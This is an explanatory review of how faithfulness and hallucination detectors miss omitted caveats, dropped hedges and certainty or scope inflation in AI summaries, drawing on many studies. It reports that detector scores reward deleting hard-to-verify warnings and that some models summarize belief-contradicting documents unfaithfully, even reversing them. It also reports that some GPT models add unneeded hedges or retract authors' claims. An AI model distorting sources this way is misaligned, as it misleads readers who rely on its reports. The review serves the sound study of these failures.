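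Judges that have the source may also rely on general knowledge. In the tests by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, the errors that all four models missed most often were true details absent from the source, such as the name of the asteroid Ryugu in a summary of an article that never mentioned it. When the researchers replaced such details with false ones of the same kind, GPT-4o detected 88% of them. It might similarly accept "statins reduce heart attacks" in a summary of a paper that only suggests this, because the sentence matches its general knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiment added facts and did not remove hedges.

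### Why an omission can raise the score

The averages above all have the same form, in which *u* is a piece of the output and *g* measures its support:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *g*(*u*, evidence).

The detector uses the source only to check claims that the output already contains. Its formula has no term that runs over the sentences of the source, so it cannot detect that the output has left one out. A better entailment model or judge would not change this.

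Suppose a summary of the drug D passage has three sentences. The first describes the trial and scores 0.98, the second gives the fall in blood pressure and scores 0.95, and the third reads "Dizziness made more patients stop taking D than placebo." The source supports the comparison, but a model has to work it out from the two counts, and suppose it gives only 0.60. The summary's score is

(0.98 + 0.95 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.84.

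Without the third sentence it is

(0.98 + 0.95) ÷ 2 = 0.97.

Deleting the summary's only warning raises its score by 0.12 points. (These scores are illustrative.) Removing a piece with score *x* from *n* pieces with mean *m* changes the mean by (*m* − *x*)/(*n* − 1), so a deletion raises the score whenever the piece scores below average. Deleting the first sentence instead would lower the score to 0.78. The formula therefore rewards an omission only when the omitted piece is hard for the model to verify. Warnings may be overrepresented among such pieces, since they often involve comparisons and conditions, but that would need measuring.

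Laban and colleagues give a similar example, in which removing a summary's last sentence raises its score from 0.67 to 0.985. The shortened summary deserved the higher score because nothing supported the removed sentence, but removing an awkwardly worded warning that scored just as low would have raised the score by the same amount.

A fully supported summary still scores 100% on its atomic claims after the mention of dizziness is removed, and it still passes under the all-or-nothing rule in *CLATTER*.

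The incentive matters more when developers use such scores to steer a model. Harary and colleagues apply a penalty as the model writes, so a model that ends its summary early adds no unsupported words and avoids further penalty. They checked that quality held up. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, fell only from 19.0 to 18.9. This makes wholesale deletion unlikely, but ROUGE-L would barely register one missing caveat, and wouldn't register it at all if the reference summary left it out too.

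Benchmark designers have also deliberately removed omissions from the tests. Polytope, one of the six datasets that Laban and colleagues collected, originally counted omissions as inconsistencies. Fabbri and colleagues relabelled those summaries as consistent, and Wang and colleagues dropped the dataset, on the grounds that some of its negative examples were not factual errors. Both decisions make sense for measuring unsupported content, but they allow a detector to do well on these versions of the benchmark while ignoring every omission.

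### Where a hedge disappears before the check

Splitting a text into atomic claims can erase the difference between a careful sentence and an overstated one. "The authors suggest that D may lower the risk of stroke" contains a claim about D, an attribution to the authors, and two hedges, "suggest" and "may". Whoever writes the splitting instructions has to decide how much of this belongs in one claim.

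The prompt in *CREDENCE* (2026) tells the model to keep the modality and the reporting verb, which is the right rule for this sentence. *TriQua* (2026) forbids stripping tense and grammatical markers, but it also turns a reported opinion into a fact about the opinion. For example, "Critics described the movie as thrilling" becomes "Critics expressed a positive view". The rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* keep speculation only if the text attributes it to someone. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) notes that other methods reduce sentences to a subject, a predicate and an object. The table shows the results of applying these rules by hand to versions of the stroke sentence.

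| Splitting rule | Sentence in the output | What reaches the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Keep modality and reporting verb | The authors suggest that D may lower the risk of stroke. | The same sentence |
| Turn opinions into facts about opinions | The authors suggest that D lowers the risk of stroke. | The authors expressed a positive view of D. |
| Exclude unattributed speculation | D may lower the risk of stroke. | Nothing |
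| Keep only subject, verb and object | The authors suggest that D may lower the risk of stroke. | D lowers the risk of stroke. |

In the second row, the output has lost "may", but the claim that reaches the checker is vague enough to be true. In the third, the output is never checked because it has lost its attribution.

The last row shows a different problem, because the output is faithful but produces the same claim as a summary that states the stroke benefit as fact. A checker that compares this claim with the source must give both summaries the same verdict. A lenient checker passes both and misses the inflation, while a strict one flags both, including the careful summary. If the detector also splits the source in this way, the evidence loses its hedge too, and the inflated claim matches it exactly.

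All this is certain once a hedge is gone, but how often splitters drop hedges has to be measured. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives one real case, a split that it marks as incomplete. The original sentence describes Sweden as "increasingly looking at" turning waste into energy, and the resulting claim has "is considered" instead.

*CREDENCE* backs up its prompt with a list of 27 reporting verbs, which it uses to find sentences that need care. The list includes "suggested" but not "suggest" or "may", and the check does not yet reduce words to their stems, so it would miss the drug D sentence. The prompt also tells the model to split "A because B" into A and B. In the summary about the city's parking garage, this removes the unsupported claim that B is the reason for A and leaves two true claims.

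### When the qualifier is in another passage

A longer report on drug D might say "D lowered the risk of stroke in the interim analysis" and, two pages later, "This difference disappeared in the final analysis." A summary states that D lowered the risk of stroke. The formula of Laban and colleagues keeps only the highest entailment score, which comes from the interim sentence. The later sentence has a low entailment score, so it doesn't affect the result.

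A retraction in the source cannot lower a maximum score, because adding a passage can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. The same applies to AlignScore when the original statement and its retraction fall into different chunks, and to MiniCheck when they are in different documents. SummaC-Conv uses all the scores for a summary sentence, but by default these are entailment scores only, so a source sentence that contradicts the summary scores much like one on an unrelated subject.

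Other designs never give the model the qualifier. The detector from *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* cuts the source off after 800 characters, about two and a half times the length of the drug D passage, so later text can affect the verdict only through any extra context the detector receives. The detector in *HalluScan* chooses the passage most similar to each claim. It probably wouldn't choose a retraction that begins with "This difference" and never mentions D or stroke, but that depends on how it measures similarity.

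Longer passages help if the model can combine the information in them. *MiniCheck* uses training examples in which a fact follows only from two sentences together, and illustrates the need for them with an interview about airlines. One guest says that weather and labor problems are beyond the airlines' control. Another agrees about weather but not labor, so a summary saying that "experts disagree" about both is wrong, and a checker has to read both guests' statements to detect the error.

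### Word overlap

The remaining routes depend on what a model has learned, so only tests can show how much they matter. Entailment models may, for example, accept a sentence because its words also appear in the source. "D lowers the risk of stroke" could pass this way because it reuses almost every word of the hedged original.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) with a dataset called HANS. They used templates to write sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first, and follows from it in half of the cases. They tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI, the collection that includes the pair about Waters's income. BERT got 84% right on MultiNLI's test questions, but on HANS it nearly always answered "entailment", whether or not that was correct.

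Two of the templates closely resemble lost hedges. One pairs "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" with "The lawyer saw the banker", and BERT correctly rejected the inference in only 22% of cases. The other pairs "Probably the artists saw the authors" with "The artists saw the authors", and BERT was correct in 8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

Much of this comes from the training data. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI pairs with full word overlap that were labeled entailment and only 261 that were not. When they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS, BERT did very well. It learned to handle "probably" even when they left examples with such adverbs out of the training data, so the weakness was not built into the model.

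It also hasn't gone away. *UNMASK* (2026) trained BERT-base on MultiNLI in the usual way, and the model scored about 10% on HANS pairs with overlapping words and no entailment. The paper's correction raised this to 54%, though results varied widely between runs. However, those pairs mostly test who did what to whom, not hedging.

The evidence is thinner for newer models. Harary and colleagues examined 30 cases in which their model, built on Llama 3.2 1B, wrongly accepted a text, and attributed ten of them to superficial similarity with the source. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that the language models it tested tended to do worse on inference when word overlap was lower, but this is a correlation, and sentence length also varied. The entailment detector in *HalluScan* was also trained on MultiNLI, though it uses DeBERTa-v3-large, a stronger model than BERT. It plausibly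 has the same bias, but only a test on hedged sentences could confirm this.

### What the training errors look like

Few people have labelled enough real errors to train a detector, so developers create artificial ones. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), which introduced a detector called FactCC, negated correct sentences or swapped their names, numbers and pronouns. In one example, the football coach Guy Luzon becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) studied the same kind of data, including a sentence that changes iPhone 3.0 to iPhone 10. Laban and colleagues trained SummaC-Conv on 10,000 of FactCC's examples.

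Apart from the negations, these are mostly fabrications of the "840 adults" kind. A detector trained on them is unlikely to learn that a missing "may" is an error, and it might even learn to treat sentences with matching names and numbers as safe. Later fixes have often focused on the same kinds of error. Wang and colleagues noticed that AlignScore gave 0.97 to a sentence that misspelled the Archduchess Marie Louise as "Mari Louze", and 0.02 to a correct one that wrote 2,000 feet without the comma. They then added more altered names and numbers to the training data.

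*MiniCheck* instead leaves the claim unchanged and removes a supporting sentence from the document, so that the model learns to detect missing evidence. But the edited document would contain a hedged version of the claim only by accident.

Harary and colleagues come closer to what is needed. An earlier version of their model struggled with subtle errors, including general statements with too little support. They had GPT-4 write summaries with four kinds of error, one of which merges several facts into an inaccurate generalization. Training on these summaries raised the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for unfaithful text from 44.7 to 47.6 on one of their two test sets. The gain is small, and the test doesn't show which kind of error produced it. They didn't prompt GPT-4 to drop hedges, so it is still unknown whether examples of that kind would fix the problem.

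### Yes-or-no verdicts

Losing a hedge may lower a detector's score without changing its verdict. If an entailment model gives 0.97 to the hedged stroke sentence and 0.62 to the inflated one, both count as supported at the 0.5 threshold that *MiniCheck* uses, and the result doesn't show the drop of 0.35. Averaging has a similar effect. If nine sentences score 0.98 and an inflated tenth scores 0.40, the summary still gets 0.92. Any threshold or average loses information, but only measurements can show whether lost hedges typically cause drops too small to change the verdict.

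Asking for a verdict also seems to make LLM judges less thorough. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had their four models first decide whether a summary was consistent, and list errors only if it was not. On average the models found 42% of the errors this way, compared with 57% when they listed errors immediately. The researchers suggest that having to find every inconsistency may encourage a more careful reading.

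A label between yes and no would suit "D lowers the risk of stroke", since the source supports the link but not the certainty. Min and colleagues decided against a "partial support" label because its definition can be subjective and annotators may disagree about it. They split sentences into atomic claims so that the label would be unnecessary. That works when a sentence combines a true fact with a false one, but an overstated claim can't be split into a part that the source supports and a part that it doesn't.

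## Certainty inflation

A model that rewrites a text can delete its hedges and attributions, but it can also replace them with stronger words, which is harder to notice because nothing seems to be missing. Belem and colleagues give many examples from rewrites of single sentences in scientific papers, including these:

| Source | Output | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time. | It "is" strongest the first time. | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
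| Peer influence "appears to be" a factor in antibiotic decisions. | Colleagues' opinions heavily influence the decision. | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Vitamin D and training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat. | They "significantly reduced" it. | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| "We show" that a single meal had a lasting impact. | "Our analysis proves" it. | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Participants "perceived" that advertisements broke a rule. | Participants "identified" advertisements that broke a rule. | Claude Haiku 4.5 |

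The third output turns an expectation into a measured result. The change in the last row affects the meaning even though the words look like synonyms, because "identify" implies that the violation is real and "perceive" does not.

### Measuring a change in certainty

With δ again standing for the certainty of the output minus that of the source, Belem and colleagues define *certainty distortion* as the share of outputs in which certainty changes at all:

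certainty distortion = outputs with δ ≠ 0 ÷ all outputs.

They also count increases and decreases separately, because an average of δ would hide much of the problem. If a model inflated the certainty of half its outputs and deflated the other half by the same amount, its average δ would be zero, but its certainty distortion would be 100%.

The obvious method is to score each text alone and subtract. Belem and colleagues tried this with older classifiers and found that the scores left too little room at the top. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the importance of the liver in a disease, and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. The researchers therefore don't give the texts separate scores. They have an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, estimate the direction of δ by comparing the two texts:

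1. The judge receives the source and the output as "Text A" and "Text B", without learning which is which.
2. It reasons about the signs of certainty in each, then picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.
3. It repeats the comparison with the texts in reverse order.
4. If the two answers favor the same text but differ in strength, the weaker answer counts. If they favor different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

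Testing each pair in both orders is worth the extra work because the models gave conflicting answers for between 7% and 18% of the pairs from scientific papers, depending on the model and task.

To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues showed 240 pairs to 129 people with at least an undergraduate degree. Each person compared 20 pairs, which gave about 11 human judgments per pair. People disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25, so the researchers compared each person with the average of the others. The mean rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.34 for a person and 0.47 for the judge. The judge is therefore a better guide to the typical reader than a randomly chosen reader is, although 0.47 is only a moderate correlation.

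The judge also raises some false alarms. In an earlier test, the researchers used other models to rewrite scientific sentences to be more certain, less certain or equally certain. A simpler version of the judge got the direction right for 91 of 100 strengthened sentences and 99 of 100 weakened ones. But it also reported a change in 13 of the 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, including nine increases. Some of those rewrites may have changed the certainty, since three of the researchers often disagreed about such pairs. Even so, noise could account for most of a 13% certainty distortion, but not most of a 60% one.

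### Results by task and model

The scientific sentences came from SPICED, a dataset introduced in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022), which pairs findings from papers with news and social media versions. Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase 397 of these findings and rewrite them as a *New York Times* journalist would. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and simplified them for patients. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they expressed uncertainty, so the rates for ordinary reports are probably lower.

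| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Inflations per deflation, science | Inflations per deflation, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
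| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. Llama 3.3 70B changed certainty the most in both paraphrasing tasks, but it weakened X-ray sentences more often than it strengthened them.

Part of any imbalance could arise because a heavily hedged sentence can hardly become less certain. To check this, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the sources with the most certain quarter. All the models except GPT-5.4-nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings and weakened 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. The two groups were the same size, so the limits on how far a sentence's certainty can move cannot explain the gap.

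Most of the changes were small. The rate for news rewriting falls to between 4.3% and 15.6% if it includes only pairs in which the judge found one text "clearly" more certain. Even then, four of the five models inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. These lower figures are probably closer to the share of outputs that would change a reader's mind than the higher ones, which count any shift in tone the judge noticed.

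Human journalists also change certainty. The same judge found a difference in 23.9% of the human-written news versions in SPICED, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models. The comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists had more context and weren't trying to restate one sentence. It still suggests that the models change certainty more often than the news stories they learned from. Peters and Chin-Yee found a similar gap between models and human summarizers for overly broad claims.

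Larger models did better in some families. On news rewriting, certainty distortion was 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 66.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69.5%, slightly better than the smaller Gemini. GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, was no better than GPT-5.4-nano, but it mostly weakened certainty instead of inflating it. It inflated only 15.1% of the findings, so it weakened about 31%. On X-ray paraphrasing, size made no consistent difference.

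Language models usually pick each token partly by chance. Belem and colleagues repeated the science tasks with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable token, and distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly through more inflation. Randomness therefore does not explain the errors either. Stronger wording seems to be these models' default, and developers who reduce randomness to make output more careful may make it less so.

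The researchers also tested whole documents, using a judge that first matches each claim in the source with its counterpart in the output. Between 15% and 25% of the claims in 500 academic abstracts changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. For full X-ray findings, the rate was 2% to 5%. No one has compared this version of the judge with human annotators, so these figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

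### Rewriting a rewrite

An X-ray report may be rewritten several times, for instance when an AI system summarizes it for a clinical note and then summarizes the note for a referral letter. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, and compared every version with the original.

Most of the change in scientific findings happened in the first round, but the change in X-ray sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share it had weakened stayed roughly flat. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

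The X-ray sources contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones (4.84 against 1.54). This may explain the difference, because a sentence with several hedges can lose them one at a time. Each loss may look acceptable to someone who compares a version only with the one before it, so a checker has to compare each version with the original report.

### Asking for the same certainty

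The simplest remedy is to tell the model to preserve the original's certainty. Belem and colleagues added instructions to the science prompts to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty in the original. With all three, average certainty distortion fell from 64.3% to 41.9% for news and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases.

The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty about equally, and the request to preserve certainty made the two about equally common. Before any of the instructions, the models inflated 26.7% of the paraphrased findings and deflated 23.9%; afterwards they inflated 19.4% and deflated 20.7%. On average the outputs were now about as certain as their sources, but two in five still differed in certainty from their own source, and a patient who reads an overstated report doesn't benefit from someone else's being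 understated.

An instruction like this can correct a general lean towards strong wording, but it doesn't specify whether "indicates" is stronger than "points to" in a particular sentence. The paraphrasing prompt made this harder by instructing models to avoid copying phrases from the source, so they had to look for substitutes even for hedges that were already right. The X-ray paraphrasing prompt had no such rule, and distortion was lower there, although the texts also differed in other ways. Some of the remaining 40% must also be false alarms by the judge.

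Belem and colleagues suggest giving models feedback on each output, or generating several candidates and rejecting those that change the source's certainty. A user can also make the task easier by asking the model to keep the hedges word for word.

### Possible causes

Models may have picked up the habit of dropping hedges from the kind of text they are imitating. All five models showed more distortion in news than in paraphrases, and several used openings typical of science journalism. One paper reported studies that "provide evidence" that growth factors can be used to make amputation wounds regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that "Scientists have discovered" this. But a plain request for a paraphrase gives models no such style to imitate, and they still changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of scientific findings.

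Compression is another partial explanation, because hedges are easy to cut. Shorter outputs inflated certainty more often. Yet when Belem and colleagues looked only at news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still inflated certainty in about half of them.

Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims that match their stated views and weaken claims that conflict with them. They asked the models for their views on the SPICED claims and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to explain the changes.

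Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found a strong effect of belief in a different setting. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which fitted the models' beliefs in one version and contradicted them in the other. Both versions presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers had models summarize the documents and measured

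FaithGap = faithful summaries of agreeable documents (%) − faithful summaries of disagreeable documents (%).

Every model that had been trained to follow instructions had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, with only 66.7% of its summaries of disagreeable documents faithful. The unfaithful summaries took several forms: some reduced "confirmed" to "claims", others inserted words such as "debunked", and some reported the opposite of what the document said. (The last of these is fabrication, since it contradicts the source.)

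The two results are compatible. Many of Zahraei and colleagues' documents contained medical misinformation, social prejudice or false arithmetic, which models have strong reasons to reject. On political and moral questions, where the models had no firm belief, the gap was close to zero. Models probably resist a typical SPICED finding, such as one about graduates' job satisfaction, just as little. Belief can therefore explain why a model tones down a false health claim, but it poorly explains why models routinely drop a "may".

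Some evidence suggests that preference training may contribute to certainty inflation. In this stage, a model learns from pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked one as better. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which models came to favor confident wording after such training, and human raters penalized expressions of uncertainty. Zahraei and colleagues compared training stages directly, using intermediate versions released by the developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3. The gap for Tulu-3 70B was 4.2 points after the model had learned to imitate example answers and 31.2 after direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training. For OLMo-3 7B, it rose from 5.0 to 11.3.

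That shows preference training can make a model less willing to report what a source says. The researchers measured how models treat claims the models reject, so the result doesn't show that the same training removes hedges. Running Belem and colleagues' test on the same intermediate versions would check this more directly.

Sometimes the inflation is already in the source's abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had the open model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly papers from eight journals stated their main result in different sections. In six of the journals, including *Healthcare* and *Molecules*, the discussion made the weakest claim and the abstract a stronger one. The exceptions were in the humanities and social sciences. A model blocked by a paywall may have only the abstract. Even a perfect summary of it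 would then sound more certain than the paper's discussion, and comparing the summary with the abstract would reveal no error.

### Lost attribution

News stories and legal documents often express doubt by attributing a claim to someone. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested whether AI tools keep these attributions when journalists use them to search documents. They collected 300 items about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, almost all news articles and legal documents. They put five questions to ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from uploaded documents. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases.

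Of the 40 responses, 12 (30%) contained at least one error that the researchers classed as a hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. A few responses contained made-up quotations, but most errors were of two other kinds. Some responses described a document in ways its text didn't support, for instance by claiming that its author had written it for a general audience. Others presented opinions as facts, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift. For example, one response stated the dangers of TikTok as fact when the source was a senator's opinion at a hearing.

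Hedging doesn't fix this. Some responses used the phrase "is seen as" about TikTok without identifying who held the view. A reader can tell that this is an opinion, but not whether it came from a judge, a competitor or a politician running for office.

Hagar and colleagues started with an existing classification of hallucinations, which has categories for errors such as wrong numbers and dates. Almost everything they found fell under "miscellaneous", so an evaluation that reported only the specific categories would have missed most of the problem.

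The study doesn't establish how common attribution drift is, because one person labelled all the responses and the 30% figure also includes invented descriptions and quotations, which count as fabrications here. NotebookLM's lower rate might come from its citations, as the researchers suggest, or from other differences between the tools. Its responses contained the same kinds of error, so a sentence with a citation may still not make clear whose view it reports.

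### From association to cause

Researchers measured exaggerated causal claims long before chatbots existed. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, studied 462 press releases about health research from 20 leading British universities, together with the original papers and 668 news stories. They graded causal claims on a seven-point scale. The lowest two grades were for texts that stated no relationship or denied one, and the other five were:

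- drinking wine "is associated with" increased cancer rates
- drinking wine is "linked to" cancer risk
- drinking wine "might increase" cancer risk
- drinking wine "can increase" cancer risk
- drinking wine "increases" cancer risk

Among press releases about studies that could only show correlations, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When the press release exaggerated, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The simplest explanation is that journalists repeated what universities sent them, though they might have exaggerated the more exciting findings anyway. A follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reports that such claims later became less common. An AI system that summarizes an exaggerated press release can repeat the exaggeration.

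Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, turned these gradings into a test for computers. They merged the grades into four levels: no relationship, correlation, conditional cause ("might cause") and cause. A press release exaggerates if its main claim is at a higher level than the abstract's, and downplays if it is lower. In 663 pairs of press releases and abstracts, the release exaggerated in 144, downplayed in 113 and matched the abstract's level in 406.

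Their best detector, built on the small language model RoBERTa, reached an F1 score of only 61 out of 100. The hardest pairs had a conditional causal claim in one text and a direct one in the other, a difference that dropping the word "might" can create.

Wright and Augenstein got better results by grading each text alone and comparing the grades than by training a model to judge the pair directly (an F1 of 57 against 47 with the same small amount of data). Belem and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about certainty. Separate grading probably did better in Wright and Augenstein's test because four broad levels are easy to assign separately and the correct answers were themselves based on comparing levels. Differences in tone within a level, such as "suggested" against "strongly support", are visible only when the texts are side by side.

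Neither scale can replace the other, because a causal claim can become stronger while its wording becomes less certain, as in the earlier example of fathers' conversations and adolescents' dieting.

Current models understand the difference between correlation and cause, but they don't always make that distinction in their answers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tested four language models on the same statistical relationships in academic and practical settings. The models were careful about causation in 91.7% to 100% of academic responses, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% of responses that gave practical advice. Asking them to reconsider the judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships" raised the rate to between 71.4% and 100%.

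These models were giving advice, not rewriting a text, but many people ask for both at once, such as when they upload a paper and ask what it means for them. The follow-up request worked much better than Belem and colleagues' instruction to preserve certainty, but it also set an easier task. The models only had to show some caution about causes, while a faithful rewrite has to show the same amount of caution as the source.

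### When models weaken claims

Some recent models have the opposite fault. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. Another model then looked for ungrounded qualifications, which are sentences that limit or question a claim without basis in the paragraph.

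The authors' original paragraphs analyzing results contained 0.04 of these per 100 words. The rate was 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 1.30 for GPT-6-astra. GPT-6-astra also softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%, compared with 12% and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one round of criticizing and then revising a paragraph, GPT-6-astra and two other GPT models retracted between 11% and 25% of the claims. One paper had claimed that its network had better stability properties, and the revision said "we therefore do not claim" this.

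When Liao and colleagues asked the models only to polish the paragraphs, none added ungrounded qualifications. Asking for scientific accuracy brought most of these qualifications back, and asking the models to address a reviewer's likely concerns produced the most. The same model can therefore inflate or deflate a claim depending on the purpose of the rewrite, so a test with a single prompt may find only one of the two faults.

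Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared GPT-6-astra's revisions with the full papers, concentrating on claims it seemed to have retracted. It had changed 48 of the 58 claims they checked. Both students considered 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. Added qualifications were warranted less often. Of 60 from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

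Justifiably retracting a claim can make a paper more accurate but misreport what its authors believe. That would be a distortion in a summary, but authors who asked for help with peer review may want this change, as long as they notice it before they submit.

AI reviewers may encourage redundant hedging. When Liao and colleagues deleted only the ungrounded qualifications from revised paragraphs, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Four human readers found GPT-6-astra's defensive versions harder to read than its polished ones, and rated the authors' apparent certainty at 3.4 out of 5 in the defensive versions, compared with 4.4 in the polished ones. A developer who used such AI scores to reduce overstatement could end up training a model to hedge everything.

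Doctors' edits to AI-written notes give some idea of whether too much or too little certainty is the bigger problem in practice. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 sections of draft notes, which two commercial systems had written from recordings of visits, with the versions that clinicians signed. In 4,803 sections, clinicians replaced text that had no hedges with text that had some, and in 3,135 they did the reverse. Judged by the hedging words they changed, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 more certain.

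This fits the idea that AI drafts sound too sure, but the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest. The clinicians' replacements were longer than the original text, which left room for more hedges. Dividing the reported hedges by the average word counts gives almost the same rate before and after editing, about 2.9 and 3.0 per 100 words. The researchers also didn't compare the drafts with the recordings, so a new "possibly" might restore a doubt the doctor voiced during the visit or record one that came later. Substitutions of one hedge for another are better evidence because length affects them less. The most common substitution, which clinicians made 71 times, changed "likely" to "possibly".

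## Scope inflation and tense shifts

An output can claim more than its source while sounding no more confident. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes of this kind in AI summaries of research. The drug D passage shows what each would look like:

| Change | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified claim to generic | "D lowers blood pressure in people with hypertension." | Drops the age range and the mildness of the condition |
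| Past tense to present | "In adults aged 65 to 80 with mild hypertension, mean systolic pressure falls 4 mmHg more on D than on placebo over 12 weeks." | Keeps every detail, but turns one result into a rule |
| Description to recommendation | "Doctors should consider D for older adults with mild hypertension." | Adds advice that the passage doesn't give |

The changes overlap. Peters and Chin-Yee define a generic as a present-tense statement, so turning the trial's past-tense result into a generic also shifts its tense. This overlap matters a lot for their figures.

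Whether a claim counts as scope inflation can also depend on how much of the source a checker receives. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well language models back up clinical claims with quotations, classifies a claim as scope inflation only if the quotation itself names a narrower group than the claim. Otherwise, the claim counts as an unsupported addition. The drug D passage gives the age range in one sentence and the suggestion about stroke in another. A checker that received only the stroke sentence would classify "D may lower the risk of stroke at any age" as an addition, although the full passage shows that the claim widens the age range.

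### How Peters and Chin-Yee counted

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. They used 200 abstracts, 25 from each of eight leading journals. Half came from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The 100 full articles reported clinical studies in the same medical journals. They chose four of the models in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025, so all ten are now well behind current systems.

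Two researchers marked a text as *generalized* if any of its claims about results was a generic, used the present tense or recommended an action. Otherwise they marked it as *restricted*. A third researcher, who didn't know which texts were which, marked 100 of them, and agreement was high (kappa 0.79 to 0.95). Wührl and colleagues' annotators agreed far less on generality, probably because they had to judge how broadly a claim applied, which is harder than identifying the tense of a verb.

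The main measure compares totals:

net overgeneralization = generalized summaries (%) − generalized source texts (%).

A summary that narrows a claim therefore cancels one that broadens a claim in the net figure. This has little effect on the results for the newer models, which rarely narrowed claims. Asked simply to summarize 100 medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 and narrowed 3, for a net figure of 45.

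The table gives net figures for the medical abstracts, in percentage points. The step-by-step prompt instructed models to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps. The accuracy prompt instructed them not to introduce any inaccuracies. Only six models received all three prompts.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
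| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | | |
| Claude 2 | −1 | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | | |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | | |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

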